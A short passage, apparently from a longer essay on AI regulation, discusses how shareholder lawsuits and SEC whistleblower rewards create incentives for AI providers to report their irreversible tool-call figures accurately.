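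Investors also worry mainly about overstated figures, while regulators worry about understated ones. Shareholders usually sue over exaggerated usage, because companies are tempted to exaggerate how much people use their products. The risk of such a lawsuit protects the denominator of the example trigger, since a provider that inflated its total tool calls to lower the irreversible share would also be misleading investors about its growth. Understating the irreversible calls is less likely to lead to a shareholder lawsuit, unless the discovery later hurts the share price.

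A stock exchange listing gives employees a financial reason to speak up, though. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An engineer who knows the usage report leaves out one of the company's products may be the only person able to show the logs are incomplete.
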